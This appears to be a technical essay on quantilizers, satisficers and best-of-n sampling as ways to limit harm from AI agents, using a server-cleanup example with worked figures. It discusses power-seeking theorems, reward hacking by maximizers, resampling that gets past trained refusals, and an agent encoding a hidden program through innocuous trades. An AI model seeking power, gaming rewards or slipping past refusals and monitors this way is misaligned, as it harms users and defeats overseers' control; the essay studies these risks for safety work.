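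| Utility of the ghost | Utilities of the two fruits | Assignments | What passes | Chance of surviving |
|---:|---|---:|---|---:|
| 0 | 10 and 5 | 2 | Both fruits | 100% |
| 5 | 10 and 0 | 2 | The ghost and one fruit | 50% |
| 10 | 5 and 0 | 2 | The ghost and one fruit | 50% |

The satisficer is certain to survive under two of the six assignments and equally likely to survive or die under the other four. According to the paper's caption, two thirds of the assignments strictly favour the fruits. This is true of the other three decision rules in the comparison, but not of the satisficer. A maximizer would choose the ghost under two assignments and a fruit under four.

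Averaged over the six assignments, the satisficer survives two thirds of the time, the same as the maximizer. Assigning the utilities in every possible way treats the three outcomes alike, so each has an average probability of 1/3, whatever the threshold, as long as at least one outcome meets it. The two fruits together therefore have an average probability of 2/3.

Their Proposition A.11 generalizes the example. Let A and B be two groups of options, where B contains n copies of A. A copy is a part of B that we can get from A by swapping the labels of some outcomes, without changing the full set of options or the other copies. Here, the fruits contain two copies of the ghost. By the proposition, if we consider every reassignment of any given utilities, those that make the agent more likely to choose from B than from A are at least n times as numerous as those that do the reverse. In the Pac-Man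 table, two assignments favor the fruits and none favor the ghost, not counting the four ties.

The proof relies on the agent responding only to expected utilities, so swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry also swaps their probabilities. If a goal makes the ghost more likely than the two fruits together, this swap makes the cherry alone more likely than the ghost, and therefore the fruits together more likely too. Swapping the ghost with the apple gives another such goal. Each goal that favours the ghost thus leads to two different goals that favour the fruits, and Turner and Tadepalli show that no two starting goals lead to the same result.

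The proposition gives the same n-to-1 guarantee for maximizers, for agents that minimize utility, and for agents that draw a few options at random and take the best. The result therefore still applies if a uniform satisficer replaces a maximizer. It doesn't apply to an agent that always takes the same action, because changing that agent's utilities doesn't change its choice. It also may not apply to an agent that gives ordinary actions more weight, since that agent's choice depends on more than utility.

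### Why staying alive is the larger set

In these models, being dead or switched off is usually a single final outcome, while an agent that keeps running can still reach many. The set of outcomes that require survival therefore contains many copies of the one that doesn't. Turner and Tadepalli call moving towards the larger set "power-seeking", meaning that it keeps options open.

They illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. An agent picks uniformly at random from the screens it could be looking at after 1,000 steps, then plays to reach the one it picked. It will almost always leave the first room, because far more of the possible screens are outside that room than inside it, with different rooms, scores and inventories.

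Turner and Tadepalli consider a case in which the player has five possible actions and dies unless it climbs down the ladder at once. An agent that picks its first action uniformly at random dies four times out of five, whereas one that picks uniformly among distant outcomes nearly always survives. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. The tendency to stay alive therefore depends on the agent choosing among outcomes and being competent enough to reach them. DQN, an early deep learning system for Atari games, never found its way out of the first room, so no choice of reward could have made it leave.

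### What counting goals leaves out

The size of a set depends on how the model divides up outcomes. If the model recorded which of the four ghosts killed Pac-Man, there would be four ways to die and two to survive, so a uniform satisficer would die two thirds of the time on average.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, turns this into an objection to an earlier version of the theorem, which covered optimal agents. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can enter but never leave. In each state it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything else the agent could do, and going there is best for most goals. A defender of the theorem can accept this, but then the danger has an easy remedy. Or the defender can reply that a sophisticated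 agent would see all of Dreamland as much the same and value it accordingly. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply, but accepting it means giving up the idea that we can predict what agents will do by counting states.

The second reply doesn't work for a uniform satisficer, because it does count states. If its designer gave it a large Dreamland whose states passed the threshold, it would usually go there. But this protection would depend entirely on how the states are listed, and a finer description of the outside world would remove it.

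Thorstad's other objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has, not on versions of that goal with the values rearranged. It isn't by luck that someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, rather than the reverse. Adding blackmail and murder to their options increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, but doesn't make them any more likely to commit one.

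The server example shows how far the average over goals can be from one agent's behaviour. Averaged over every possible reassignment of the seven figures for space freed, a uniform satisficer with a threshold of 100 GB would choose C, D or F in 3/7 of cases, or 43%. With the actual figures, it chooses one of them 50% of the time. If the threshold is 150 GB, the average is still 43%, but with the actual figures the agent always chooses one of them.

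Predicting a trained system's behavior also requires knowing which goals training tends to produce. *Counting arguments* gives an example where counting fails badly. A neural network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, although almost none of the functions that fit those examples get even half of the other sums right. The share that do is too small for standard software to calculate. Researchers have also found networks that fit their training data but fail on new data. These networks are close to the ones that ordinary training produces, but ordinary training doesn't produce them.

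People disagree about whether such counts are worth anything. In the discussion of *counting arguments in ai safety*, a forum post that applies Bertrand's paradox to AI goals, one commenter argued that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of dividing up the possibilities, unless someone built the answer into the division. The post's author replied that this is itself a counting argument, about divisions instead of goals, and that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs easily. The author still accepts counts as some evidence, but gives them less weight the further they are from how training works. That seems right for trained systems. A uniform satisficer is different because its designer wrote the count into its rule for choosing, so counting the options on a known list predicts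 the probabilities of its choices exactly.

Turner and Tadepalli note that their results don't prove that anyone will build an agent that seeks power over people. They add that an agent may stay switched on for reasons its users endorse, and that they don't yet see how to apply the theorem to environments that have infinitely many states and that the agent sees only in part.

### Testing an agent by splitting and merging

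A reviewer can test whether an agent's choices depend on how its options are described by changing only the description. The agent should report its choice without carrying it out. The reviewer replaces one drastic option with ten equivalent versions, compares the choices before and after, and then does the same with a harmless option. In the server example, twenty runs with each list are enough. An agent that ignores duplicates will still choose to wipe the disk one time in six on average, and will choose it eight or more times in only about 1% of such tests, while an agent that counts every entry will choose it fewer than eight times in about 0.4%.

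The reviewer then merges options that have the same effect and checks again, because an agent may ignore exact duplicates but still count small variations as separate options, such as deleting the same directories in a different order. When the agent writes its own plans, there is no list for the reviewer to edit, but the reviewer can change the agent's tools instead, for example by offering ten deletion tools that all do the same thing.

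If the choices stay the same, the agent may be grouping options by effect or splitting a fixed probability among duplicates. Ten ways to wipe the disk would then share the original probability of 0.005. A reviewer still needs to ask where the groups or probabilities came from, since the agent may be consistently using bad ones.

If the choices change, the designer should fix the list, write down what counts as one option and why, and prevent anyone with a stake in the choice from adding entries. The reviewer should report the range of expected harm across the lists a reasonable person might have written. For the lists tried here, expected harm ranges from 77 to 677, and the original six options give 193.5.

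## Weighting the random choice by ordinary behaviour

Uniform choice goes wrong on the server because it is as likely to wipe the disk as to clear old build files, although people do the first one time in 200 and the second about one time in three. The usual remedy is to draw from the base distribution, keeping only the options that are good enough. This reduces expected harm from 193.5 to 11.4. The result also no longer depends on how the list describes the options, because people don't wipe disks more often when a list details the ways to do it.

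### Taylor's quantilizer

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent of this kind in 2015 and called it a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* describes it as a compromise between a person and a maximizer. The designer chooses a fraction q between 0 and 1, and the agent then does the following:

1. It ranks the options from highest to lowest value.
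2. It goes down the ranking and adds up the base probabilities until the total reaches q.
3. If the last option would take the total past q, it counts only the part of that option's probability that fits.
4. It draws one of the counted options, in proportion to the probability it counted for each.

An option x above the cut-off therefore has probability b(x)/q. The option at the cut-off gets the remaining probability, and the options below it get none. With q = 1, the agent chooses each option as often as people do. As q approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the options that people sometimes choose.

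In the server example, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 keeps the full probability of F (0.005), C (0.03) and D (0.015), and 0.05 of E's 0.15. Dividing each by 0.1 gives a 5% chance of wiping the disk (F), 30% of deleting the backups (C), 15% of moving the archive (D) and 50% of asking the owners (E).

| q | Chance of wiping the disk | Average GB freed | Expected harm | Highest harm the bound allows |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
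| 1 | 0.5% | 117.5 | 9.15 | 9.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.6% | 126.9 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 139.5 | 17.8 | 18.3 |
| 0.1 | 5% | 247.5 | 89 | 91.5 |
| 0.01 | 50% | 650 | 550 | 915 |

### The 1/q bound

The last column comes from a short proof. Let h(x) ≥ 0 be the harm done by option x. The agent never gives an option a probability above b(x)/q: options above the cut-off get exactly that, the one at the cut-off gets at most that, and the rest get nothing. Multiplying by h(x) and adding up gives

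Σ p(x) h(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ b(x) h(x)

The expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The proof assumes only that harm is never negative, so the designer doesn't have to foresee how the agent might go wrong. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even if nobody can be sure that any particular apple is.

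Taylor also proved that no other rule with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected value. If a rule gave some option x a probability above b(x)/q, and all the harm fell on that option, the rule would break the bound. A rule that keeps the bound for every possible harm must therefore give each option a probability of at most b(x)/q. The quantilizer maximizes expected value within these limits by giving options their maximum probability, starting from the top of the ranking, until the probabilities sum to 1.

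An agent could instead maximize a weighted sum of value and resemblance to human behaviour, but it would then settle on a single option. When there are very many options, each has a tiny base probability, so the agent's losses can be unlimited even if people do little harm on average (Carey, 2019, *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*).

The bound covers one decision, and the risk can grow quickly over many.

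### How the threshold's height affects the bound

An agent that draws from the base distribution until an option is good enough is also a quantilizer. Its q is P(S), the base probability of the acceptable set, which the designer sets only indirectly, by choosing the threshold.

| Threshold (GB) | Options that pass | P(S) | Expected harm |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 100 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.80 | 11.4 |
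| 110 | A, C, D, E, F | 0.55 | 16.2 |
| 120 | C, D, E, F | 0.20 | 44.5 |
| 150 | C, D, F | 0.05 | 178 |
| 300 | C, F | 0.035 | 229 |
| 500 | F | 0.005 | 1,000 |

At 300 GB the agent does 25 times as much harm as people do. This harm is still less than the 550 it would do by choosing uniformly between C and F, but most of the protection from the weighting is gone. P(S) can also fall when the threshold stays the same. If someone has already cleared the build files and the logs, only C, D, E and F free 100 GB, and expected harm rises to 44.5. If the owners also have nothing to release, it rises to 178.

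A quantilizer with a fixed q has the opposite weakness. With q = 0.5, its expected harm can't exceed 18.3, but if the job needs 300 GB, it frees enough only 7% of the time. A designer can combine the two approaches by setting both a threshold and a minimum for P(S). The agent draws a batch of proposals, counts how many pass, and reports back without acting if too few do. With a minimum of 0.5, it would accept a 110 GB job but decline a 120 GB one.

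Choosing the minimum is harder. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, gave their quantilizing agent a fixed threshold and left open how it might adapt the threshold as it learns. If a catastrophe has probability c under the base distribution, its probability under the quantilizer is at most c/q, as Demski (2020) notes in *Recursive Quantilizers II*, so the bound gives no protection unless q is greater than c. Demski suspects that the bound normally gives no protection when the options are whole question-answering systems that help to design their successors. Few such systems closely fit the designers' data, and many equally coherent ones have different values, so catastrophic choices may be more common than good ones.

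### Where the guarantee fits

Carey asks when quantilizing beats the two obvious alternatives, maximizing and imitating people. In this analysis, what the designer wants is the sum of an explicit value, which the agent sees, and an implicit part, which it doesn't. The only assumption about the demonstrations is that people lose at most k on the implicit part on average. The answer depends on how large the implicit part can be in each direction:

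- If it can be arbitrarily bad but only moderately good, quantilizing has the best guarantee. When it can't be positive at all, the guarantee is the quantilizer's expected value minus k/q.
- If it can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, either maximizing or imitating has the best guarantee.
- If it has no limit in either direction, only imitation has any guarantee.

Hidden benefits can offset hidden harm in the average. Suppose half of what people do has an unseen benefit of 1,000 and the other half an unseen harm of 1,000, so that k is zero. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 may select exactly the harmful half. The 1/q bound still holds, since average harm only doubles from 500 to 1,000, but the benefits that made ordinary behaviour acceptable are gone. MIRI lists this among the method's known weaknesses. It matters most for broad tasks with distant consequences. Clearing a disk has few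 hidden benefits to lose, so the server falls under the first case.

Even there, imitating people may give the best available guarantee. Lowering q raises the expected value but also raises k/q, so it improves the guarantee only if fairly common options are much better than average. If each unit of harm on the server is as bad as losing 10 GB of space, imitation guarantees 117.5 − 91.5 = 26, while q = 0.8 guarantees only about 12 and the guarantee for q = 0.5 is negative.

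The method also depends on how harm varies with value. It works well when many options have high value and low harm, and only the very highest values come with great harm. On the server, every option that frees more than 120 GB is harmful, so no choice of q gives a safe way to free 300 GB. The agent often picks mediocre options when q is large, and mostly drastic ones when q is small. Choosing at random among options whose value is close to the maximum doesn't help, because an agent that accepted anything worth at least half as much as the best option would always wipe the disk. A better approach is to change the task so that safe options are easily good enough, for instance by keeping a store of disposable files on the server.

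### Imitating the best demonstrations

Carey tested quantilization on three simulated tasks where the agent received a flawed score. People first demonstrated each task. The quantilizer then ranked the demonstrations by the flawed score and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction.

| Task | Demonstrations | Flawed score | What the maximizer did |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish |
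| Hopper | 3,835 | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers did what the designer wanted better than the maximizer on all three tasks. In Hopper, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also did substantially better than the imitator, but larger values of q made little difference. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator.

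The theory didn't predict this pattern. Only Video Pinball met the conditions for a guarantee, because the hidden part there could only be a penalty for trapping the ball. A shortage of data is one plausible reason for the poor result. The top 1% of 380 games is about four games, compared with 38 demonstrations in Hopper. The proof also assumes that the agent can sample the base distribution exactly, whereas these agents had to learn it from the data left after selection. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that a quantilizer avoids a maximizer's worst behaviour, but weak evidence that it improves on copying people.

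### A maximizer with a few bits

One argument that quantilizers are nothing new is that a q-quantilizer performs about as well as a perfect maximizer whose output can be at most log₂(1/q) bits long. A random number generator can produce a long numbered list of options from the base distribution. About one in every 1/q of them belongs to the top fraction q, so the first good one will have a number around 1/q. Writing down that number takes about log₂(1/q) bits, or 6.6 bits when q = 0.01. A maximizer that can only output a number from the list can therefore do as well as the quantilizer.

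The other half of the argument is that the quantilizer is as dangerous as a maximizer limited to short messages, which people who worry about superintelligent maximizers don't usually consider safe. If some n-bit program would produce a disastrous but very effective plan, a base distribution that favours short programs gives the plan a probability of roughly 2^(−n), and a quantilizer with q that small will find it.

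This half of the argument relies on the base distribution favouring short programs. A distribution of what people do can give a short, disastrous program almost no probability. Suppose a robot imitates people, and a quantilizer picks from the top quarter of its actions. This is equivalent to giving a maximizer two bits to choose among four samples of human behaviour. The maximizer can pick the best of the four, but it can't use the two bits to write a program. The argument is right about how little selection a quantilizer does, but whether that selection is dangerous depends on the base distribution.

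### Language models as base distributions

*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from. The obvious candidate is a language model trained to predict human text. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, suggests telling such a model that it is a good person who wants to accomplish the task, then letting it continue by describing how it would do so. The agent then draws several descriptions and returns the best.

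Returning the best of n samples has a bound on harm similar to a quantilizer's, though it isn't exactly quantilizing. The returned answer is one of the n samples, so its harm can't exceed their total harm, which averages n times the base harm. On the server, taking the best of ten samples does about 80 units of harm, compared with 89 for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

Jermyn doubts that the method is worth the computation it takes. Getting log₂(1/q) bits of selection takes about 1/q samples, so ten bits take about a thousand, and a larger model might be a better use of the computation. Jermyn also argues that the gain in ability comes with a matching loss of safety. If the model is asked for better and better biology, it first writes as an able biologist, then as one more able than any alive, and eventually perhaps as a deceptive AI posing as a biologist. A commenter replied that a quantilizer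 is meant to be safer than a trained maximizer, not safer than the model it samples from, and that an unsafe training distribution is a bigger worry than the filtering.

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind similarly expects satisficers and quantilizers to lose a lot of performance, because they restrict all of the agent's planning and not just the dangerous part. It doesn't expect them to be worth that loss. This objection is strong when the task demands exceptional answers, but much weaker for a task like the 100 GB job, where 80% of ordinary behaviour already passes.

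Carey points out in a short forum note that a language model answering a prompt can itself count as a quantilizer, with q equal to the probability that a person would have written that prompt. If people would write an unusual prompt only once in a million documents, the bound allows a million times the harm of ordinary text. Adding "you are the most capable expert in the world" to the prompt may lower q far more than the threshold does.

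Several recent papers study best-of-n sampling, in which a learned score is used to select among n outputs from a language model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that as selection gets stronger, true quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. When quality rises and then falls, the best n comes just before the fall, and a designer can find it only by measuring true quality on some sample. One of the paper's methods, best-of-Poisson, also draws the number of samples at random, to approximate the best trade-off between the score and distance from the original model.

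*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) adds a threshold in the form of a learned safety check. The agent returns the answer with the highest learned score among those that pass, but the check also passes some unsafe answers. How often the agent returns one of these depends on how often the original model produces them and on how high their scores can go. If the agent instead picked at random from the answers that pass, their scores would no longer matter, as with Armstrong's siren worlds.

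*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) still picks the highest-scoring answer, but first lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers. The paper proves that this method outperforms ordinary best-of-n in a deliberately simplified model. The penalty acts a little like a base distribution, since both make unusual answers less likely to be chosen, but it doesn't cap any option's probability.

The random draw itself belongs in ordinary code, because a language model told to choose B 25% of the time may choose it at a quite different rate. *Sample What You Say* (2026) studies how to train language models to sample from a distribution stated in the prompt.

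### Imitators that can't rule things out

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model trained to imitate people on limited data can't rule out everything they would never do. It therefore gives such behaviour a small probability, especially when the behaviour is simple and the situation is new, and an optimizer can then seek that behaviour out. Suppose nobody on the server would ever delete the user database, but the imitator gives this a probability of 0.001. If deletion ranks near the top by value, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 will choose it 10% of the time.

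Cohen and colleagues prove a version of this for an idealized imitator. After any unprecedented event, there is a policy that earns nearly the highest possible reward and stays close to the imitator in KL divergence, however safe the imitated people were. The divergence required depends mainly on how simply the goal and the event can be described. More training data helps only by making unprecedented events harder to describe, and it does so extremely slowly. The argument about short programs also applies again here, because an open-minded imitator does favour simple behaviour.

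Their experiment used Mixtral, an open language model, as both the base distribution and the environment. The agent played a teacher and earned reward when the student, played by Mixtral, replied with positive sentiment. Over a whole conversation, the agent could diverge from Mixtral by at most 10 or 20 nats (about 14 or 29 bits). The agent learned to say nothing, and a silent student counted as neutral, which earned a reward of 0.5. Once both sides had fallen silent, staying silent added almost nothing to the divergence. GPT-3.5 judged the original model's conversations better than the agent's 85% of the time with the smaller limit and 89% with the larger.

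A distance of 10 nats corresponds to an event with a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence, so the agent's behaviour was probably further from that of real people than from that of the model imitating them. The agents were weak and the failure was mild. The experiment also didn't test the theory's claim that high-reward behaviour tends to be simple. It did show that a limit on distance from an imitator can still permit behaviour no person would choose.

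One proposed remedy is an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible model of human behaviour gives it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person for help. With high probability, it never makes an action more likely than a real person would, so a 1/q bound relative to this imitator also holds relative to people. Nobody yet knows how to compute this imitator efficiently.

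### After training for reward

Most language models that people use have had further training for reward, usually with a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. The ideal result of such training is

p(x) = b(x) exp(u(x)/β) / Z

where β sets the strength of the penalty and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets this as the original model conditioned on evidence about what people prefer, which makes it sound close to a quantilizer. The thesis separates this from the stronger claim that models trained in practice behave that way.

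A quantilizer multiplies an option's probability by at most 1/q. Even in the ideal version, the exponential has no such cap, and it favours the highest values most. With β = 200 GB on the server, the trained agent exerts 0.88 bits of pressure, almost the same as the 0.87 bits of a quantilizer with q = 0.5. But it wipes the disk 19.5% of the time, compared with 1% for the quantilizer, and its expected harm is 206, compared with 17.8. *MONA* (2025), a paper on reward hacking, makes the general point that distance from the original policy isn't directly connected to how dangerous an action is.

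If a designer then uses the trained model as the base distribution, the 1/q bound still holds, but it multiplies an expected harm of 206 instead of 9.15. With a threshold of 100 GB, P(S) is 0.87, compared with 0.80 for ordinary behaviour, so the acceptance rate looks slightly better, but expected harm is 237. To keep the original bound, the designer has to sample from the model as it was before reward training, or at least use that earlier model's probabilities to cap how often the agent may choose each option.

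## Repeated decisions and repeated draws

The 1/q bound limits the expected harm of a single draw, but an agent in use makes many decisions, and people or programs may make it draw several times for the same decision. Over many decisions, a rare bad option eventually comes up. When someone redraws until they like the result, a rare option they like becomes common.

### Many separate decisions

If a bad option has probability p in each decision and the draws are independent, it occurs at least once in n decisions with probability

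1 − (1 − p)^n

On the server, this gives the following chances of wiping the disk at least once:

| Decisions | People | Ordinary behaviour, keeping what passes | Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | Uniform choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 5% | 16.7% |
| 10 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 40% | 84% |
| 100 | 39% | 47% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 99.8% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Over 100 decisions, an agent that draws from ordinary behaviour until an option passes has a 47% chance of wiping the disk at least once. Most of that risk comes from ordinary behaviour itself, since people making the same number of decisions would have a 39% chance. But an agent may make as many decisions in a day as an administrator makes in a year, so an error rate that is tolerable in a person may be too high for an agent.

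Expected harm grows only in proportion to the number of decisions. After 100 decisions the agent has done 1,144 units of harm on average and people would have done 915, so the ratio is still 1.25. The 1/q bound holds for the total harm as long as the harms of separate decisions simply add up.

The agent could instead draw one option and use it for all 100 decisions. If each decision concerned a different server, the agent would have a 0.6% chance of wiping all 100 disks and would otherwise wipe none. The average number of wiped disks is 0.625 with either method. Reusing a draw makes sense if wiping one disk would be as bad as wiping all 100, and is a poor idea if the organisation could survive losing one server but not all of them.

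### Choices that combine into a plan

Harms aren't always additive. Someone can restore a wiped disk from the backups, and can live without the backups while the disk is intact, but losing both may be far worse than the sum of the two losses. In two decisions, people would wipe the disk and delete the backups with probability 2 × 0.03 × 0.005 = 0.0003. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes each action ten times as likely, so it does both with probability 0.03, 100 times as often as people.

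If each of n steps can become 1/q times as likely, a particular sequence can become (1/q)^n times as likely. Even the mild threshold of 100 GB, with q = 0.8, allows a factor of 9.3 after ten steps and about 5 billion after 100. This is why ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, as MIRI mentions in its summary of Taylor's results.

The remedy is for the agent to rank complete plans by total value and draw once from the top fraction q, so no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as under ordinary behaviour. In the server example, a quantilizer that draws a pair of decisions from the top tenth of pairs loses both the disk and the backups with probability 0.003 instead of 0.03.

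In a simple game, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 twice and earns the sum, and ordinary behaviour is to name numbers uniformly at random. With q = 1/8 in each round, the agent always names numbers above 0.875 and earns 1.875 on average. Ordinary behaviour produces such pairs with probability 1/64, so the agent makes them 64 times as likely. If the agent instead draws once from the best eighth of all pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5, it earns 1.667 on average and makes no pair more than 8 times as likely. An agent that chose each number separately would need q = 0.354 to stay within the same factor of 8, and would earn only 1.646 on average.

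When events can intervene between steps, the agent has to draw a policy instead of a fixed list of steps. It needs a base distribution over whole policies and must sample about 1/q complete policies to find one in the top fraction q. Drawing only once keeps the factor of 1/q from compounding, but the risk in ordinary behaviour still accumulates over many decisions. People would wipe the disk in 39% of runs of 100 decisions, so a bound of ten times that figure is above 100% and provides no guarantee.

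### Quantilal control

Comparing whole policies one by one quickly becomes impractical. Quantilal control avoids this for finite Markov decision processes, which model step-by-step choice with a finite number of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state s has a known reward R(s).

The designer supplies a reference policy σ, such as what people would do. Each state may carry a hidden penalty, which is never negative. The method assumes that the penalties add up over time and that their expected total under σ is at most some amount η. Later rewards and penalties are discounted at the same rate.

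Let Z_π(s) be the share of discounted time that an agent following policy π spends in state s. The worst possible penalty falls entirely on the state where the agent spends the most time relative to people. The policy with the best guarantee therefore maximizes

Σ Z_π(s) R(s) − η × max over s of [Z_π(s) / Z_σ(s)]

The first term is the expected reward. The second penalizes the agent according to the largest factor by which it visits any state more often than people do. With a single decision, that factor is 1/q, and the formula reduces to Carey's guarantee, which is expected value minus k/q.

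If the discount shrinks by the same factor at every step, the best policy needs to look only at the current state, as an ordinary optimal policy does. Unlike an ordinary one, it may have to choose at random. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, proved that a computer can find such a policy exactly in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some power of the problem's size.

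The method's weak point is its assumption that penalties add up. In the server example, a designer can satisfy this assumption by adding a state for "disk and backups both gone", so that the formula penalizes the agent for reaching that state too often. Other cases need far too many states. Suppose an agent buys or sells one share every minute, each with a base probability of one half, while another computer records purchases as 1s and sales as 0s. After a million minutes, that computer runs the record as a program. No single trade is suspicious, but by choosing its trades the agent could write any million-bit program. To catch this, the designer would have to include the whole record in the state. The designer also has to know the transition probabilities, so the method suits small, well-understood systems better than an agent working on the open internet.

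### Redrawing until someone likes the result

Suppose the agent draws ten times uniformly from the acceptable set on the server, and someone keeps the option that frees the most space. That option is F, wiping the disk, if F is drawn even once, which happens with probability 1 − (5/6)^10, or 84%. Expected harm rises from 193.5 for a single draw to 854. If the draws are weighted by ordinary behaviour, the same procedure raises the chance of wiping the disk from 0.6% to 6.1%, and expected harm from 11.4 to 98.

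There is a simple bound on how much pressure this adds. Relative to a single draw, the KL divergence of best-of-n selection is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n

in natural units, as *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) sets out. To see where it comes from, give each option a rank between 0 and 1, so that a single draw has a uniformly random rank r. The highest of n ranks has density n r^(n−1). The divergence is the average of log(n r^(n−1)) under that density, which is log n plus n − 1 times the average of log r. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula.

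For ten draws the bound is 1.40 natural units, or 2.02 bits. The formula is exact when no two draws can tie. With only six options, draws often repeat, and the true divergence on the server is 1.86 bits. As n grows, the formula keeps rising, but the true divergence levels off at log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits, its value when the agent always picks F. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) finds the same levelling off in its examples.

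The KL figure is an average, and it understates how much more likely rare options can become. Two bits correspond to a factor of 4, but selecting from ten draws can make an option up to ten times as likely, whatever the selection rule. If the n draws come from a quantilizer, an option can become at most n/q times as likely as under ordinary behaviour.

An unrecorded redo has the same effect. Suppose the agent draws plans from ordinary behaviour, keeps one that passes and shows it to an impatient user. If the plan takes more than ten commands, the user reruns the agent, up to twice. The user isn't trying to free more space, but the only short plans on the server are the three harmful ones. The reruns therefore raise the chance of getting a harmful plan from 6% to 18%, and expected harm from 11.4 to 31.6. If the log contains only the final plan, that plan looks like the result of one draw.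 A scheduler that restarts any job that runs too long would also select for short plans, without anyone deciding to redraw.

Some users redraw because they want the rare result. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 313 harmful requests of the kind they were trained to refuse. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, using the most likely word at each step. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Olmo-3-7B, the figure rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. A refusal on the first try is therefore poor evidence that a model will keep refusing a user who can try again.

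Redrawing can also reduce harm if the person rejects plans because they are dangerous. The effect depends on what the person dislikes and whether they can see the harm.

### Best-of-n with an imperfect score

Developers also redraw on purpose, using a learned reward model to pick the best of N answers. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far the result falls short of a good comparison policy. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

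C/N + √(N ε²)

C measures how rarely the base model produces the comparison policy's answers, and ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the base model's ordinary answers. With more draws, the first term shrinks because the draws are more likely to include a good answer, while the second grows because they are also more likely to include an overrated one.

Average error is a poor measure of that second risk. On the server, F makes up only 0.5% of ordinary behaviour, so a scorer that badly overrates it can still be accurate on average. But in 139 draws from the base distribution, F is more likely than not to appear, and a scorer that ranks it first will then pick it.

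Huang and colleagues tested this with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on school mathematics problems. They took the best of 8,192 answers according to four reward models of increasing size:

| Reward model | Size (parameters) | Change in accuracy, best-of-N | Change in accuracy, pessimistic method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
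| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, choosing among thousands of answers was worse than taking one at random. The last column shows their alternative, which gives an answer with score r̂ the probability

p(x) = b(x) × max(0, (r̂(x) − λ)/β)

The designer sets β, and λ then takes the value that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Answers that score below λ are never chosen. Above λ, an answer's weight rises linearly with its score instead of exponentially, so it can't exceed a fixed cap. Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows. In the experiments, the method clearly helped with the two weaker reward models and made little difference with the others.

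The formula combines a threshold with a preference for higher scores, and that preference matters when the score leaves out harm. On the server, β = 21.5 GB puts λ at exactly 100 GB. The agent then wipes the disk 18.6% of the time and does 230 units of harm on average, compared with 11.4 units if it weights all passing options by ordinary behaviour alone. A larger β would bring the agent closer to ordinary behaviour.

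Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, judge an answer by its win rate, the probability that it beats a fresh answer from the base model, since developers usually train reward models on such comparisons. By this measure, best-of-N is optimal when N is well chosen. When N is too large, it still exploits the reward model's mistakes, so they propose a variant whose performance doesn't decline as N grows. Win rate is a reasonable measure for chat answers, but it counts every loss equally, so losing because of a wiped disk would lower it no more than losing because of a clumsy sentence.

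*From Curiosity to Caution* cites earlier experiments in which combining several reward models made their mistakes harder to exploit but didn't prevent exploitation entirely.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A designer who wants at most a 1% chance of a disaster over 10,000 decisions needs to keep the probability per decision to about one in a million. This is hard to confirm by direct testing, because n independent trials without a disaster show with 95% confidence only that the probability is below about 3/n. The designer would therefore need around three million trials without a disaster.

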